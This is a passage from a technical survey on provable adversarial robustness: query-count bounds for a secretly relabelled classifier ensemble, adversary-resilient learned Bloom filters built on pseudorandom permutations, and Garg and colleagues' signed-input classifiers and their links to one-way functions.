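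Ashtiani and colleagues also show how an efficient attack can yield an efficient defence. Suppose that H contains a classifier with no adversarial risk on the task, and that a perfect, efficient attacker exists who queries only points within the allowed distance of its inputs. The learner can run this attacker on its own training examples, add all the queried points to the training set, and look for a classifier in H that labels the enlarged set correctly. The attacker's conclusions depend only on the answers to its queries, so it finds no adversarial examples for a classifier that answers them all correctly. Since the attacker is perfect, this means there are none around the training inputs.

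If H meets a further technical condition, as many natural classes do, this yields a robust classifier from not many more examples than ordinary learning needs. So if learning a robust classifier takes far more examples than that, no attacker of this kind can find every adversarial example with a constant number of queries per input.

That is some comfort to a defender, but an attacker who misses one vulnerable input in ten is not perfect and may still need few queries. Głuch and Urbanke's lower bounds are more relevant to security in this respect because they also cover attackers who miss some vulnerable inputs.

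### A bound for the secretly relabelled ensemble

Counting queries also repairs the guarantee for the ensemble of Shi and colleagues, but only for far fewer queries than they hoped. The bound below is not in their paper, but it uses only the correct part of their proof.

The server has N + 1 possible answers to a query: the N labels and the abstention symbol ⋆. An attacker with Q queries can therefore see at most (N + 1)^Q different sequences of answers, and each sequence leads it to one perturbation ρ. All of these perturbations are fixed before the owner tosses the coins for the code matrix. For a fixed ρ the columns are independent, so under Assumption 1 its probability of winning is at most (N − 1) · exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²), as for an attacker without queries. Adding up over all sequences gives

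ε ≤ (N + 1)^Q · (N − 1) · exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²).

The queries may be adaptive, which the original theorem as stated did not allow. As before, δ must measure how often the output differs from the target's sign.

One can also read the bound as a reduction. Someone who may not query the server can run the attacker and answer its queries with random guesses. All Q guesses are correct with probability 1/(N + 1)^Q, so an attacker who wins with probability ε becomes a no-query attacker who wins with probability at least ε/(N + 1)^Q. For ten classes, each query divides this guaranteed probability by 11. This matters if one prefers the weaker assumption that good perturbations exist but are infeasible to find, because the assumption would have to exclude even attackers who find one with a probability as small as 11^(−Q).

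For N = 10, δ = 0.3 and r = 0.05, the exponent is −0.02M. With 500 models, the bound is 0.5% after one query, 5% after two and 54% after three, and it exceeds 1 after four. With 10,000 models, it is 0.3% after 80 queries. Keeping the bound at the same level takes about 120 more models for each further query. As in the case without queries, using the exact binomial probability instead of Hoeffding's inequality tightens the bound, and this lowers the requirement to about 47 models per query. The table gives the largest number of queries for which each version of the bound stays below 1.

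| Models M | Queries, with Hoeffding's inequality | Queries, with the exact binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 82 | 212 |
| 120,000 | about 1,000 | about 2,500 |

Q again counts every query made since the owner drew the code, including queries from attackers who share what they learn. To rely on the Hoeffding version, an owner with 500 models would have to retrain all of them after every third query.

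For ten classes, the larger rows matter little in practice, since an owner who trusts Assumption 1 can train all 511 useful groupings instead. Training every grouping is not feasible with many classes, but the bound also gets worse because each answer can reveal more. With 1,000 classes and the same δ and r, each query adds about 345 models to the number required under Hoeffding's inequality.

A better bound would have to use the fact that most answers are predictable and reveal far less information than the maximum. How much less depends on the trained networks. The artificial learning algorithm for which the original theorem fails shows that Assumption 1 alone does not determine the amount.

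### How many queries real attacks use

Label-only attacks now need far fewer than the 10,000 adaptive queries per image that boundary attacks took when Shi and colleagues designed their defence. Rossi (2022), in *DeltaBound Attack*, designed and tested a label-only attack for at most 1,000 queries per image. The attack saves queries partly by checking whether the boundary is closer in a new direction than in the best direction found so far. This check takes one query, while measuring the distance to the boundary takes about four to eight. Rossi reports the average size of the perturbations after 1,000 queries, not the share of images on which the attack succeeds within a fixed radius, so the result does not translate directly into an adversarial error.

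At the end of 2025, researchers were still trying to reduce the number of queries. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, described that number as a major obstacle to using such attacks in practice. A month later, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, reported success with far fewer queries. They attacked ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 200 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Any wrong label counted as a success. The perturbation radius was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 13 on the scale from 0 to 255, where the usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 8. The table compares their attack with two older ones, HSJA and RayS, in the same test.

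| Queries allowed per image | HSJA | RayS | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 16.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 15% | 25% | 66% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 97.5% |

A variant of the new attack with a fixed setting succeeded on 37% of the images within 10 queries. Liu and colleagues report that their attack typically needed only 10 to 20 queries against four commercial image-labelling services, including Google's and Baidu's.

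These networks had no secret relabelling and never abstained, so the success rates do not carry over to the ensemble. An attacker on the ensemble has to get past a region where the server answers ⋆ and reach the codeword of another class. This should take more queries, though nobody has measured how many more. The query counts still indicate how many queries a guarantee has to cover. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a bound for 1,000 queries requires about 120,000 models for ten classes and about 345,000 for a thousand classes. At an error rate of 1%, Theorem 4 covers only 4 queries, which is fewer than any of these attacks needs.

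Liu and colleagues tested their attack against Blacklight, a defence that records past queries to recognise an attack in progress. Blacklight detected none of their attacks, so enforcing a small query budget by detecting attackers and cutting them off may not work.

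## Learned Bloom filters: a proof from one-way functions against adaptive queries

Counting queries protects the ensemble only against attackers who make a limited number of them. Learned Bloom filters, which test whether an item belongs to a stored set and use a classifier to save memory, can have a much stronger guarantee. Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi (2024) proved in *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* that an attacker gains almost nothing from any polynomial number of adaptive queries, provided that one-way functions exist. The proof for the ensemble with secretly relabelled classes, by contrast, needed a new assumption about neural networks.

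### A compact test of membership

A Bloom filter tests whether an item is in a set. It always returns yes for members and usually returns no for non-members. A yes for a non-member is called a false positive.

The standard design, from 1970, uses k hash functions and an array of m bits that all start at 0. Each hash function maps an item to a position in the array. To store an item, the filter sets the bits at its k positions to 1. To look up an item, it checks those positions and answers yes if all k bits are 1. Storing more items never turns a bit back to 0, so a member always gets a yes. A non-member gets a yes only if other items have set all its bits. With 2 megabytes for 1.7 million web addresses, or about 9.4 bits per address, this happens for about 1.1% of non-members.

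A learned Bloom filter puts a classifier in front of an ordinary Bloom filter. The owner trains the classifier on members and non-members of the set, and it gives each item a score, which estimates the probability that the item is a member. If the score reaches a threshold τ, the learned filter returns yes immediately. Otherwise it looks the item up in the ordinary filter, which is smaller because it stores only the members that the classifier missed. This can save memory when members have something in common. Malicious web addresses, for example, may differ from harmless ones in their length or number of digits.

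The model also gives attackers a new target, because the filter says yes to any item the model scores highly. Almashaqbeh and colleagues describe two attacks that Reviriego and others published in 2021. An attacker with black-box access finds one item that gets a yes and changes a few of its bits to produce more items that do. An attacker who knows the model can change the features it relies on, for example by removing the "s" from "https" in a harmless web address.

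### Four games

For a Bloom filter, adversarial error is the probability that an attacker finds a new false positive. Naor and Yogev defined the basic game in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (2014), and later work calls it the always-bet game.

1. The attacker chooses a set S of n items.
2. The challenger draws its random bits and builds a filter for S. If the filter is a learned one, the challenger also trains the model.
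3. The attacker submits up to t queries, choosing each in the light of earlier answers.
4. The attacker names an item x* that is neither in S nor among its queries. It wins if the filter returns yes for x*.

x* can be any item, because there is no perturbation radius. Let φ be the filter's ordinary false positive rate. An attacker who guesses blindly wins with probability about φ, and the filter is secure if no efficient attacker can win with probability above φ plus a negligible term.

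Almashaqbeh and colleagues adapted this game to learned filters and added others. In the *full adaptivity* game, the attacker can also run the algorithms that build the filter and train the model, and it sees everything in the filter's memory except the secret keys. In the *partial adaptivity* game, the attacker chooses only a share α of the t queries and the challenger draws the rest at random, but the attacker sees all the answers. This second game is meant to represent a service with both honest and hostile users.

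The *bet-or-pass* game, which Naor and Oved, in *Bet-or-Pass*, introduced for ordinary filters, lets the attacker decline to name an item. It measures success by a profit:

- 1/φ if the attacker bets on x* and x* is a false positive;
- −1/(1 − φ) if the attacker bets and x* is not a false positive;
- 0 if the attacker passes.

At φ = 1%, a successful bet earns 100 and a failed one loses about 1.01. A blind guess has an expected profit of φ · (1/φ) − (1 − φ) · 1/(1 − φ) = 0. The filter is secure if every efficient attacker's expected profit is at most negligible.

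### A filter that sometimes always returns yes

The option to pass matters because a low average error can hide a rare disaster. Almashaqbeh and colleagues show this with a deliberately flawed filter. Take a secure filter with a false positive rate of 0.5%, and change the building procedure so that, with probability 0.5025%, the result is a filter that returns yes to every query. The attacker's chance of winning the always-bet game is now

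0.005025 + 0.994975 × 0.005 = 1%.

The flawed filter is therefore secure in the always-bet game at φ = 1%, and also in the full adaptivity game. But an attacker in the bet-or-pass game can look at the memory, or query a few arbitrary non-members, and bet only if the filter is in the bad state. This attacker never loses a bet, and its expected profit is 0.005025 × 100, or about 0.5.

Naor and Oved give a practical reason to worry about this. Suppose 1,000 web proxies each use the flawed Bloom filter to record which pages are in their cache, and a false positive causes a slow, useless search. About five of the proxies would have a filter in the bad state, and an attacker could find those five and flood them all at once.

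The games for classifiers have the same weakness. Garg and colleagues average the attacker's winning probability over training runs, so a learning algorithm that produces a useless classifier once in a hundred runs and a perfect one otherwise has an adversarial risk of only 1%.

Ideally, a filter's answers to non-members would look like independent tosses of a biased coin, even to an attacker who chooses the queries adaptively. Naor and Oved formalized this as a *monotone test*, which checks whether any pattern of false positives occurs noticeably more often than it would with such a coin. They proved that every filter secure in the bet-or-pass game passes all efficient tests of this kind. Lotan and Naor, in *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters*, later constructed a filter that passes all these tests but is not secure in the bet-or-pass game, so security in that game is the stricter requirement.

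### Hiding the items behind a key

Naor and Yogev's defence uses a pseudorandom permutation. A permutation maps each string in a set to a string in the same set, with no two going to the same one. A pseudorandom permutation is a family of permutations, one for each secret key. No efficient attacker who submits strings and sees where they go can tell a member of the family from a permutation chosen at random from all permutations of the set. People usually use a block cipher such as AES in practice, but any one-way function is enough in theory to build a pseudorandom permutation.

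The owner picks a key K, encrypts every item under K before storing it, and encrypts every query before looking it up. Queries for stored items still return yes, because the same item always encrypts to the same string. The only extra memory is the key, typically 128 bits.

Almashaqbeh and colleagues use this idea to build a learned filter called PRP-LBF. It has two ordinary filters, each with its own key. One stores the members that score at least τ, and the other stores the rest.

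1. The model scores the item.
2. If the score is at least τ, the system encrypts the item under the high-score key and looks it up in the high-score filter.
3. If the score is below τ, the system encrypts the item under the low-score key and looks it up in the low-score filter.

The model therefore only determines which filter checks each query. Honest users still benefit from it. If most non-members score low and the low-score filter holds few items for its size, most honest queries go to a filter that rarely errs.

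### The hybrid argument

The proof is a *hybrid argument*. It changes the real game step by step into an idealised game that is easy to analyse, and bounds how much the attacker's winning probability can change at each step. Almashaqbeh and colleagues prove the result for a single keyed filter and then apply it to both filters. The argument below treats the two filters together.

1. Start with the real game, which the attacker wins with probability ε.
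2. Replace the high-score filter's keyed permutation with a truly random one. Suppose this changed the winning probability by some amount Δ. Then we could tell the two permutations apart with advantage Δ, by running the attacker against a filter that uses the unknown permutation and checking whether it wins. Since the keyed permutation is pseudorandom, Δ must be negligible.
3. Do the same for the low-score filter, at the cost of another Δ.
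4. In the game that remains, x* is new, so the random permutation sends it to a random string that no earlier item occupies. The earlier answers and the contents of the memory concern other items and don't help to predict this string. The attacker might as well have looked up a random string, which is a false positive at the filter's ordinary rate.

The attacker still controls which of the two filters it faces, because it can choose an x* with a high or a low score. The bound is therefore

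ε ≤ max(φ_high, φ_low) + 2Δ,

where φ_high and φ_low are the false positive rates of the two filters. (Step 4 also adds a tiny term because x* cannot land on an occupied string.) If we assume that nobody can distinguish AES from a random permutation with an advantage above 2⁻⁴⁰, the reduction adds about 2 × 10⁻¹² to a false positive rate of perhaps 1%. In Lamport's signature scheme the reduction multiplied the assumed bound by 2n, but here it only doubles Δ.

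The proof makes no assumption about the model, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker has poisoned the training data, as Almashaqbeh and colleagues point out. But a poisoned model could give every member a high score. If the owner had fixed the sizes of the two filters before training, this would overload the high-score filter and raise φ_high. The owner should therefore size the filters after training.

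### Memory and false positives

Suppose an ordinary learned filter uses m bits, of which m_C are for its backup filter. The corresponding PRP-LBF uses m + m_C + 2λ bits, where λ is the length of a key in bits. Two 128-bit keys take 32 bytes, so nearly all of the extra memory is for the additional filter.

With a fixed memory budget, the choice between a learned filter and a plain keyed filter depends on the share of queries that are hostile. Almashaqbeh and colleagues take the example above, with 2 megabytes for 1.7 million addresses, and give 1 megabyte to the model and half a megabyte to each filter. They report that PRP-LBF has a lower false positive rate than a plain keyed filter of the same total size when at most half of the queries are hostile.

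The paper's formulas and parameters do not reproduce this cutoff. If half the members score high, each filter has 4.7 bits per item and a false positive rate of 10.4%, which is also the bound under full attack. The plain keyed filter's rate is 1.1%. Even with no hostile queries, the formulas give PRP-LBF a rate of 5.3%. It does better than the plain filter if about 85% of the members score high, but only until about 3% of the queries are hostile. The megabyte used for the model helps only with honest queries, so an owner who expects mainly hostile queries should use it for a larger plain filter.

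Almashaqbeh and colleagues also measured false positive rates on a public collection of about 223,000 malicious and 428,000 harmless web addresses. They stored the malicious ones, then looked up a random tenth of the harmless ones. With equal memory, the learned filters had lower rates than the plain keyed filters in all but one case at small budgets, and the rates converged as memory grew. All the queries were ordinary addresses, so the test shows how much the model can help when nobody is attacking.

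### Security when the attacker may pass

The proof for PRP-LBF covers every game except bet-or-pass. A standard Bloom filter's false positive rate depends on how many bits of its array are 1, and that number varies with the key. An attacker can estimate the rate from its queries and bet only when the rate is above average. Tirmazi (2025) proved in *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* that in all practical cases a standard filter with keyed pseudorandom functions fails the bet-or-pass test.

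The failure may be harmless at realistic sizes. By a rough calculation for the 2-megabyte plain filter, the rate typically varies by only about 0.1% of its value, for example from 1.087% to 1.088%. An attacker would need around a hundred million queries to notice, and its expected profit from this source would be below 0.001, compared with 0.5 for the deliberately flawed filter. The failure still counts as a break because the profit shrinks only with the square root of the filter's size, too slowly to be negligible.

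Almashaqbeh and colleagues offer a second construction, Cuckoo-LBF, for bet-or-pass security. It keeps the model and the two-way split but replaces each standard filter with a pair of tables. This follows a design by Naor and Yogev that Naor and Oved had proved secure in the bet-or-pass game. Every item has one possible cell in each table, and the filter stores a short fingerprint of the item in one of the two. It computes the fingerprint with a keyed pseudorandom function, which behaves like a random function to anyone without the key. A lookup compares the item's fingerprints with the contents of its two cells.

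A new item's fingerprints are fresh random strings of r bits, so each matches its cell with probability at most 2⁻ʳ, whatever the cell contains. The chance of a false positive is therefore at most 2 · 2⁻ʳ in every state of the memory, and an attacker cannot raise it above this bound by waiting for a particular state.

The fingerprints in the experiments had only 4 bits, which gives a bound of 12.5%. The test software also skipped any item it could not place after 5,000 moves. These filters can therefore return a false negative for a skipped item, which a Bloom filter never does.

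### Why one-way functions are necessary

Naor and Yogev also proved the converse, that if one-way functions do not exist, an efficient attacker can defeat every Bloom filter that saves a meaningful amount of memory. For filters whose memory does not change between queries, the attack works as follows.

The function f takes a set, the random bits for building a filter, and t items. It builds the filter and outputs the t items with the filter's answers. Because f is easy to compute, an attacker could invert it efficiently if one-way functions did not exist. The attacker queries the real filter on t random items and inverts f on the items and answers. This gives the attacker a set and random bits, usually not the real ones, that produce a filter with the same answers on those t items.

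This substitute also agrees with the real filter on most other items. A filter with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ possible states, and if t is large enough, random queries will almost certainly rule out every state that differs much from the real one. The attacker then searches for a new item for which the substitute returns yes. With the constants in the proof, the real filter also returns yes for that item about nine times in ten.

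The number of queries is polynomial but large, about ten trillion for the 2-megabyte filter, although the proof isn't optimized to keep it small.

Together with the keyed construction, this shows that compact filters secure against any polynomial number of queries exist if and only if one-way functions do, so no proof could rely on a weaker assumption. By contrast, nobody has shown that a secure ensemble of secretly relabelled classifiers requires the assumption that Shi and colleagues make about trained networks.

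An attacker with unlimited computing time can invert any function, so the owner has to limit how many queries such an attacker can make. Naor and Yogev construct a filter that withstands t queries from an unlimited attacker and uses on the order of n log(1/φ) + t bits. Each further query adds a constant number of bits, whereas the ensemble needs dozens of additional trained models per query for its bound.

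### Keyed filters in databases

*LSM Trees in Adversarial Environments* (Tirmazi, 2025) applied the keyed permutation to LevelDB and RocksDB, two widely used storage engines. Both keep records in sorted files on disk, with a Bloom filter in memory for each file, so a lookup can skip files that don't contain the record.

An attacker who knows the hash functions can insert records chosen to set as many new bits as possible. About m/k such records set all m bits of a filter with k hash functions, and lookups of absent records then have to search every file. An Apple M2 computer took about 11 seconds to find these records for a 4-kilobit filter. In tests with ten million records, filling the filters made lookups of absent records take twice as long in LevelDB and eight times as long in RocksDB.

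Encrypting the record identifiers cut these lookup times under attack by 60% in LevelDB and 78% in RocksDB. It also made lookups of existing records 30% and 6% slower, respectively, and insertions 39% and 49% slower.

The security theorem for the whole database states the same bound as for a single filter, but one lookup may consult many filters. With ten files, each with a filter whose false positive rate is 1%, about 10% of lookups for absent records cause at least one needless read even without an attack, so the bound has to add up the rates of all the filters.

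The other problem is that the software uses AES in counter mode, which flips some of the identifier's bits according to a stream that depends on the secret key and a starting value. Lookups work only if the same identifier always gives the same result, so the starting value is presumably fixed. In that case, the software flips the same bits in every identifier. Two encrypted identifiers then differ in exactly the positions where the originals differ, which almost never happens with a random permutation. The proof does not cover such a mapping, although the mapping did weaken the attack in the tests.

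### Why the proof does not extend to images

A Bloom filter's errors have an exact definition because an item is either in S or not, and the challenger can check this without deciding whether two inputs look alike. The drawback is that correctness depends only on membership in S. If a browser uses a filter of known malicious addresses, a malicious address that nobody has listed yet counts as a non-member, so the filter is correct to return no for it, although the user gets no warning.

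Membership also depends only on whether an item is identical to a stored one, and encryption preserves this while hiding everything else. If an attacker finds a false positive and changes one character, the new address encrypts to an unrelated string, so attacks that look for more false positives near a known one no longer work.

An image classifier can label photographs it has never seen only because photographs of the same kind of object share learnable features. If the owner encrypted every photograph with AES before training, two nearly identical pictures of a dog would become unrelated strings. The network could memorise its training set, but on new photographs it would do no better than chance. Using the network as the model in PRP-LBF wouldn't help either, because the filters behind it would match only the exact photographs they had stored.

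Keyed defences for images therefore have to leave some of the structure intact. The pixel shuffling used by Iijima and colleagues left enough structure for their networks to recognise the images, but also enough for the query-based Square attack to succeed.

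## A classifier of signed inputs that only a forger can fool

A digital signature reveals whether anyone has changed a photograph but leaves it readable, whereas encryption would hide the features that a classifier needs. In 2019 Garg and colleagues used signatures to build a classifier whose adversarial examples exist but are infeasible to find. They describe their result as the first proof that limits on an attacker's computing time can make a classifier more robust. However, the classifier needs every input to be signed, and photographs normally aren't.

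### Signing the inputs

The construction starts with any classification problem and a classifier h whose ordinary error rate on it is α. Small alterations may fool h on a much larger share of inputs. Garg and colleagues change the problem so that these alterations still exist but a polynomial-time attacker can no longer use them.

In the first attempt, whoever supplies the inputs holds a secret signing key and attaches a signature σ to each input x. The classifier checks σ with the matching public verification key, and returns h(x) if σ is a valid signature on x and ⋆ otherwise. An attacker who alters x would need a valid signature on the altered version, and cannot compute one without the signing key.

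This does not fit the usual definition of a learning problem, in which the learner receives only labelled examples. Here the learner would also need the verification key, and a designer allowed to pass on extra information could simply pass on a robust classifier. Only the holder of the signing key could produce new examples, but the security game lets the attacker draw as many as it likes.

Garg and colleagues therefore generate a fresh pair of keys for every input and also attach the verification key to the input, so anyone can produce examples. But an attacker could replace the attached key with its own and sign the altered photograph, so the key needs protection too.

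The supplier protects the key with an error-correcting code, which turns it into a longer string of n bits. The simplest code repeats every bit. With 64 copies of each bit of a 256-bit key, n is 16,384, and an attacker who flips 32 copies of the same bit can make that bit unreadable. Better codes spread the information more evenly and can correct a fixed share e of wrong bits, wherever they are. With e = 1/8, a code of the same length corrects any 2,048 flips.

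A complete input then consists of x, σ and the encoded key, written [vk]. The classifier works as follows.

1. Decode the verification key from [vk].
2. Use the key to check whether σ is a valid signature on x.
3. If it is, return h(x). If not, return ⋆.

The only secret in this scheme is the signing key, which the supplier can delete after signing the input. The classifier contains no secrets, unlike the ensemble with secretly relabelled classes.

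### The proof of Theorem 8

By Theorem 8, a polynomial-time attacker who may flip up to e·n bits of the complete input wins with probability at most α plus a negligible term. By the same theorem, an attacker with unlimited time can do about as much damage as it could to h alone if it flips a few extra bits.

The signature on an unaltered input is always valid, so the new classifier makes exactly the same errors as h and has error rate α. Suppose an attacker receives (x, σ, [vk]) and returns an altered input (x′, σ′, v′) that the classifier mislabels.

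1. The attacker has flipped at most e·n bits in total, so v′ still decodes to the original key.
2. The classifier did not abstain, so σ′ is a valid signature on x′ under that key.
3. If x′ = x, the wrong label is h(x), and h was already wrong about the original input. This has probability at most α.
4. If x′ ≠ x, the attacker has produced a valid signature on something the supplier never signed, which is a forgery.

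The attacker's winning probability is therefore at most α plus its probability of forging a signature. To use the attacker, a forger draws a labelled example, requests a signature on it, encodes the verification key, and gives the attacker the result. Whenever the attacker wins by changing x, its output contains a forgery, so the forger succeeds at least as often as the attacker wins this way. Each key signs only one input, so a one-time scheme such as Lamport's suffices for this half of the theorem.

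The forger also has to answer the attacker's queries, which it can do by running h itself if h runs in polynomial time. The same argument works if the attacker knows every parameter of h, so the bound holds even with adaptive queries and white-box access to h.

An attacker with unlimited time first looks for an x′ within b flips of x that h gets wrong. It then tries every signature until one is valid for x′. If signatures are ℓ bits long, replacing the old one takes at most ℓ flips, so the attacker needs at most b + ℓ flips.

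The unlimited attacker can succeed with few changes only if signatures are short. A Lamport signature contains a whole string for each bit of the message, so it is longer than the message. Garg and colleagues instead use signatures whose length grows only as a power of log n, which requires one-way functions that take exponential time to invert. They need this stronger assumption only to show that the unlimited attacker succeeds with few changes, not to make the classifier safer.

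### An example with bit lengths

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits. Suppose the signature has 512 bits, and the code turns a 256-bit verification key into 16,384 bits and can correct errors in up to 2,048 of them. The photograph, signature and encoded key together make an input of 41,472 bits.

Suppose also that h is wrong about 5% of untouched photographs, but for 60% of them some change to five pixels would make it wrong. Five pixels contain 120 bits, so an attacker with unlimited time can win 60% of the time with at most 120 + 512 = 632 flips. A polynomial-time attacker may flip 2,048 bits, more than three times as many, but wins at most 5% of the time, plus its chance of forging a signature. If we assume that this chance is at most 2⁻⁸⁰, it adds less than 10⁻²⁴.

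The protection holds up to 2,048 flips but fails by about 6,100. An attacker can generate its own key pair, and the new verification key, once encoded, will probably differ from the original in about 8,200 places. The decoder tolerates 2,048 errors, so flipping about 6,100 of those places is enough to make it read the attacker's key. The attacker can then sign any photograph with very little computation.

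A limit between these two numbers is hard to justify. For pixels, the perturbation radius is meant to keep changes too small for a person to notice. Nobody looks at the encoded key, so an attacker who can edit the file has no reason to leave most of the key alone.

### A classifier that must always answer

The classifier above is safe because it abstains whenever x has changed. An attacker can therefore make it abstain on any photograph by flipping one bit. This is not a win in the security game, but Garg and colleagues point out that some systems cannot abstain, such as one that reads traffic signs for a car.

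The second construction always returns a label, 0 or 1. An input contains an error-corrected string [x], n identical copies of a signature, and an encoded verification key. If the label is 1, the signature is valid for x. If the label is 0, the supplier puts a random invalid string in its place. The classifier returns 1 if at least one of the n copies is valid.

An attacker can turn a 1 into a 0 only by spoiling all n copies, which takes at least n flips and exceeds the budget of e·n. Turning a 0 into a 1 requires forging a signature. Theorem 14 therefore gives a negligible error against polynomial-time attackers. An unlimited attacker can forge one copy with at most ℓ flips, so it always wins when the label is 0. It wins with probability 1/2 overall, the same as against a classifier that guesses at random.

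This vulnerability comes from the choice of classifier, and could be removed by returning 1 only if more than half of the copies are valid. With the numbers above, an attacker with 2,048 flips can alter at most 2,048 of the 16,384 copies. The other 14,336 or more stay either all valid or all invalid, so the attacker could not change the output even with unlimited computing time. Garg and colleagues do not discuss this variant. Theorem 14 still holds, because it concerns one particular classifier, but the variant shows that the same problem has a classifier that is robust without a limit on the attacker's computing time.

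Similarly, instead of a signature, the supplier in the first construction could have attached a copy of the photograph encoded with an error-correcting code. The classifier would decode the copy and label the result, and no attacker within the code's error limit could change the label. Someone who only wanted a robust classifier and could redesign the inputs would not need cryptography.

### Problems where the learner's limits are the obstacle

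Garg and colleagues wanted a stronger result, about a whole learning problem and not just one classifier for it. They note that we can't expect to rule out robust classifiers for tasks like image recognition, because people are robust classifiers. But we can ask whether any polynomial-time learner will find one.

In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) had already listed four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable. Perhaps no robust classifier exists, or finding one takes too much data or too much computation, or nobody has yet discovered the right algorithm. They showed that data is often not the problem. If a finite family of classifiers contains a robust one, the number of examples needed to find a robust classifier grows only with the logarithm of the family's size, although the search may take exponential time.

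They also constructed a task where computation is the obstacle to robust learning, at least for learners that use only approximate averages over the data. Most standard training methods, including gradient descent, are of this kind. An ordinary classifier for the task is easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes exponentially many such averages.

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) replaced this restriction on the learner with a cryptographic assumption in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*. In their task, one class is random strings and the other is strings from a generator whose output looks random to anyone who cannot factor a certain large number. They stated that someone who knows the factors can classify the strings efficiently even after large perturbations.

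Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, disputed that last part. The known method tries every way of undoing the attacker's flips, so it is efficient only if the number of flips stays constant as the strings get longer. For strings of 1,000 bits and five flips, it has to try about 8 trillion combinations. Whether a faster method exists is an open question in number theory.

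Degwekar and colleagues avoided the difficulty with an error-correcting code, and they needed only the assumption that one-way functions exist. Their task uses a keyed pseudorandom function F that maps each string to a single bit. An example with label y is generated like this:

1. Draw a random string x and compute F(x).
2. Let c be F(x) if y = 0, and the opposite bit if y = 1.
3. Encode x and c together with an error-correcting code, and put the bit y in front.

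A learner can classify every ordinary example correctly by reading the first bit. But an attacker can set that bit to 0 with at most one flip. After that, the label can be recovered only by comparing c with F(x), and without the key nobody can predict F(x) for a new x better than by guessing. Someone with the key can decode x and c, compute F(x) and recover the label, even after an attacker has flipped an eighth of the encoded bits. So a fast, robust classifier exists, but no polynomial-time learner can find it.

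In this task the attacker needs almost no computation, and the learner's limits cause the vulnerability. With signed inputs, a good classifier is easy to build and the attacker's limits protect it. Corollary 9 of Garg and colleagues combines the two by signing the inputs of such a robust-hard task. A classifier that reads the first bit is now safe against polynomial-time attackers, because flipping that bit invalidates the signature. Against unlimited attackers, no polynomial-time learner can find a robust classifier, because such a learner could also solve the original task by signing the training examples with its own keys.

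In the corollary, the risk against unlimited attackers is close to 1, but the correct figure for the tasks cited there is about 1/2. These tasks have two equally likely labels, so a classifier that always returns 0 is right half the time whatever the attacker does. One could repair the corollary by using labels of many bits, which are much harder to guess. The separation between limited and unlimited attackers holds either way.

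### What a gap between attackers implies

Theorem 18 of Garg and colleagues goes in the opposite direction, from robustness to hardness. Suppose polynomial-time attackers can fool a learner's classifier with probability at most α, while adversarial examples exist with probability at least β, and β is noticeably larger than α. Suppose also that drawing examples, training and running the classifier, and checking distances all take polynomial time. Then NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, contains problems that are hard on average, not just in rare cases.

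The proof turns the search for an adversarial example into a logical formula. For a trained classifier h and a test input x with label y, x′ satisfies the formula if it is within distance b of x and h gives it a wrong label. The formula has a solution with probability at least β, but a polynomial-time solver finds one with probability at most α.

To widen this gap, the proof combines many formulas. Suppose α = 5% and β = 60%, and take 100 independent formulas. On average, at least 60 of them have solutions and a solver finds solutions to at most 5. Solving the combined puzzle means finding solutions to at least 33. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the puzzle has no solution is below one in a million. A solver might still succeed some of the time, for instance by solving all 100 formulas in 5% of cases and none otherwise. The proof therefore combines many such puzzles, using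 the kind of hardness amplification that Holenstein and Schoenebeck describe, until the solver's chance of success is negligible.

If P equalled NP, an attacker could efficiently find adversarial examples about as often as they exist. Proving without any assumption that efficient attackers find them much less often would also prove that P and NP differ, so a security proof of this kind has to rely on an assumption.

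The construction assumes one-way functions, but in the other direction Theorem 18 yields only hard problems in NP. A one-way function requires a way to generate hard problems together with their solutions, and the proof generates formulas without solutions. Garg and colleagues leave open whether the result can be strengthened to give one-way functions, which secure Bloom filters do imply.

Degwekar and colleagues do obtain one-way functions, but from the hardness of learning a robust classifier. Suppose there is a classifier that is right on at least 90% of inputs under every allowed perturbation, but one fast attacker can alter the inputs so that no efficiently learned classifier is right more than 60% of the time. The altered inputs of the two classes then have very different distributions, since the robust classifier can separate them, but they look alike to every efficient algorithm.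 By a standard result, any such pair of distributions gives a one-way function if both can be sampled efficiently.

They call this a win-win result because either a robust classifier can be learned efficiently or the task is a new source of cryptography. They would be very surprised if classifying images led to cryptography, so their optimistic reading is that robust image classifiers are learnable and nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

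The theorem supports this reading only weakly, because it requires a single attacker that defeats all learned classifiers. Real attackers usually adapt their perturbations to the network they want to fool, and Degwekar and colleagues say they cannot derive one-way functions from such attackers. Known attacks also do not reduce every network to guessing. The single CIFAR-10 network that Dbouk and Shanbhag attacked stayed far above the 10% accuracy of guessing. Robust image classifiers could therefore be hard to learn without yielding a one-way function.

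### Photographs without signatures

The obvious objection to the signed-input classifier is that all its robustness comes from the signature. The classifier is no better at recognising a dog in an altered photograph, and it rejects every altered photograph. A practical version would probably store one trusted verification key in the classifier, as in the first attempt, and accept only photographs from cameras with the matching signing key. That would be useful, but it is ordinary authentication. It would reject a photograph after harmless compression and accept a genuine photograph of a road sign that somebody had altered with stickers.

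Garg and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that they claim only that such a learning problem exists. That claim is correct. If we consider only efficient learners, Corollary 9 makes it a claim about the learning problem itself. The existence of such a problem refutes the view that limits on the attacker's computation can never help.

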